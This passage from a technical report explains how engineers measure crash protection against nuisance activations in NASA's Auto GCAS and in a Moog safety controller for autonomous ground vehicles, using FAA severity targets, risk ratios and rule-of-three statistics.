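Engineers need to measure protection, the ability to detect and prevent a collision, separately from nuisance activations. Otherwise, a system could score well by never acting, which avoids all nuisance activations, or by acting constantly, which may prevent every crash. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) examines the two separately in NASA software tuned for a light civil aircraft.

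To measure how well the system prevents crashes, engineers need runs that would end in a crash without it. They can simulate thousands of these runs, varying the speed, dive angle, wind and map errors. They also need to measure how often the system intervenes unnecessarily during ordinary operation, including deliberate low flying or driving close to obstacles. For this, they can play recordings of safe trips through the software and count how often it would have intervened.

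A single score that combines prevented crashes and needless interventions would hide the trade-off between them. Suppose a design prevents 980 of 1,000 simulated crashes and intervenes needlessly four times in 200 hours of recorded flying. With a larger safety buffer, it prevents 990 crashes and intervenes needlessly 20 times. That halves the remaining crashes, but the pilot gets a needless intervention every 10 hours instead of every 50.

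Simulation cannot reveal faults that depend on something its model leaves out, such as the power a tracked vehicle needs to turn. Tests with real vehicles can reveal these faults, and engineers can make the tests safer by using soft obstacles or, for aircraft, by placing a virtual mountain in clear air. Engineers can run far fewer real tests than simulations, so they usually choose cases that appear close to the limit in simulation.

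LeClair and colleagues drew on a flight test of NASA's software with a commercially available cockpit display, autopilot and automatic throttle. The aircraft made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, including cruising, flying 500 feet above the ground and operating near airports. They report few nuisance activations and call the campaign limited. The test showed that the software can work with ordinary civil equipment, but that is far too little flying to find rare faults.

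### How serious each failure would be

Regulators tolerate a failure more often if its worst effect is mild. LeClair and colleagues draw on FAA advisory circular 23.1309-1E, which sets a target for each level of severity. For small aircraft with a single piston engine, the targets are roughly as follows:

| Severity | Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work or a slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
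| Major | Much more work, a much smaller margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or a death on board | 1 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These classes do not fit crash protection neatly. If the system fails to act, the pilot is in the same danger as without it, unless the pilot was relying on it. A needless pull-up at 10,000 feet may only startle people, but if the system turns the aircraft into a hillside, it causes a crash that could kill everyone on board.

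For this reason, LeClair and colleagues also borrow the risk ratio from systems that prevent mid-air collisions. It is the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without protection. If the system prevents all but eight of them and causes one new crash, the risk ratio is 9/100, or 0.09.

The proposal considers the risk of causing a collision separately from the ability to prevent one. Otherwise, a system could have a low risk ratio and still cause an unacceptable number of crashes in flights that were safe until the computer intervened. But if the limit on such crashes is very strict, more people die in preventable accidents while the developers gather the evidence it requires.

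### How many hours a rare failure takes to rule out

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure. If failures happen at a constant average rate r, the probability of seeing none in that time is e^(−r·n). To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 5%:

e^(−r·n) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/n

By the rule of three, a test needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once per 100,000 hours. A single vehicle running eight hours a day would take just over 100 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 200 vehicles, each running four hours a day, would take about a year.

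Even if the 61.3-hour flight test had produced no nuisance activations, the true rate could have been as high as one every 20 hours. The F-16 programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. At 95% confidence, this means that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries would fail, provided the test recoveries resemble those in service.

The FAA aims to reduce fatal accidents in US general aviation from 0.98 to 0.89 per 100,000 flight hours between 2019 and 2028. A protection system that caused one fatal accident per 100,000 hours would roughly double that rate, so such failures need to be much rarer.

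The Hill accident shows how long a fault can stay hidden. F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours, and this was the first known case in which turbulence from another aircraft had such an effect on the air data. After 600,000 hours without a case, the rule of three would have put the rate below one per 200,000 hours, and the accident is consistent with that bound. But the bound applies to the average rate across all flying, and the risk is higher for pilots who follow closely behind other aircraft in light wind.

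The rule also depends on the system staying the same. If developers change the software after 200,000 hours, those hours may not apply to the new version. If they update the autonomy software every few weeks, no version will accumulate 300,000 hours unless the fleet is very large.

### A small controller that guards a larger system

One answer is to put a small safety controller between the changing software and the vehicle. This is the runtime assurance described earlier, built as separate hardware. Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan (2025) present such a design for off-road vehicles that work among people in *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. They aim to let developers change the autonomy software quickly without weakening the safety function, and they are concerned about complexity and heavy use of open-source software.

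Moog, which makes the controller, describes it in *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated and Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. A two-channel computer monitors emergency stop buttons, satellite position, motion sensors and short-range radar. It can limit the vehicle's movement or stop it if someone presses a stop button, the vehicle leaves a permitted area or the radar detects a person nearby. Moog says the controller protects people in training without sacrificing full combat capability, which suggests that a unit could relax the controller's limits in combat.

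Moog compares the controller's reliability with two industrial safety ratings, SIL 2 and PL d. In continuous use, these correspond to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Moog also says a single fault would not disable the safety function. These are the vendor's claims about faults in the controller, and they do not cover how often the radar would miss a person lying in a ditch.

The radar also has a short range. If it detects a person 3 m away, a vehicle that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time only if it is moving slower than about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). The controller therefore suits slow movement among people better than fast cross-country driving.

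Such a controller is easier to certify because engineers can check nearly everything it does. Ten yes-or-no inputs have only 1,024 combinations, so a test program can try them all. The controller's task also stays the same when developers replace the autonomy software.

Having a controller check the autonomy software's commands also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the software gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and the controller fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through about once every 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, engineers can show the controller's failure rate by staging 3,000 dangerous commands without a failure, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. After each software update, they need only check that dangerous commands have not become more frequent, which takes about 300 hours without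 a dangerous command.

The calculation is valid only if the two parts fail independently. If both rely on the same satellite receiver or power supply, one fault can disable them together. LeClair and colleagues likewise want the autopilot and Auto GCAS to be functionally independent.

Using machine learning for perception weakens the argument further. A slow vehicle with radar can stop for anything solid without identifying it. Moog plans to explore laser scanners and stereo cameras, which could measure shapes at longer range without machine learning. But a vehicle driving fast off the road also has to distinguish tall grass from a rock or a person, and designers often use a neural network for this. There are far too many possible camera images to test them all, and retraining changes the network, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

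A network in the controller may also miss the same things as a network in the autonomy software, especially if developers trained both on similar images. Suppose those images include few soldiers in snow camouflage. If the controller misses half of the people the autonomy software misses, a dangerous command gets through once every 200 hours instead of once every 100,000.

Designers can limit this risk by letting the controller's network add obstacles but never remove one that the radar has detected. An error in the network then cannot cancel a stop that the radar has triggered. This rule also causes more nuisance activations, because the vehicle stops for harmless objects that the radar detects, even when the network correctly identifies them as harmless.
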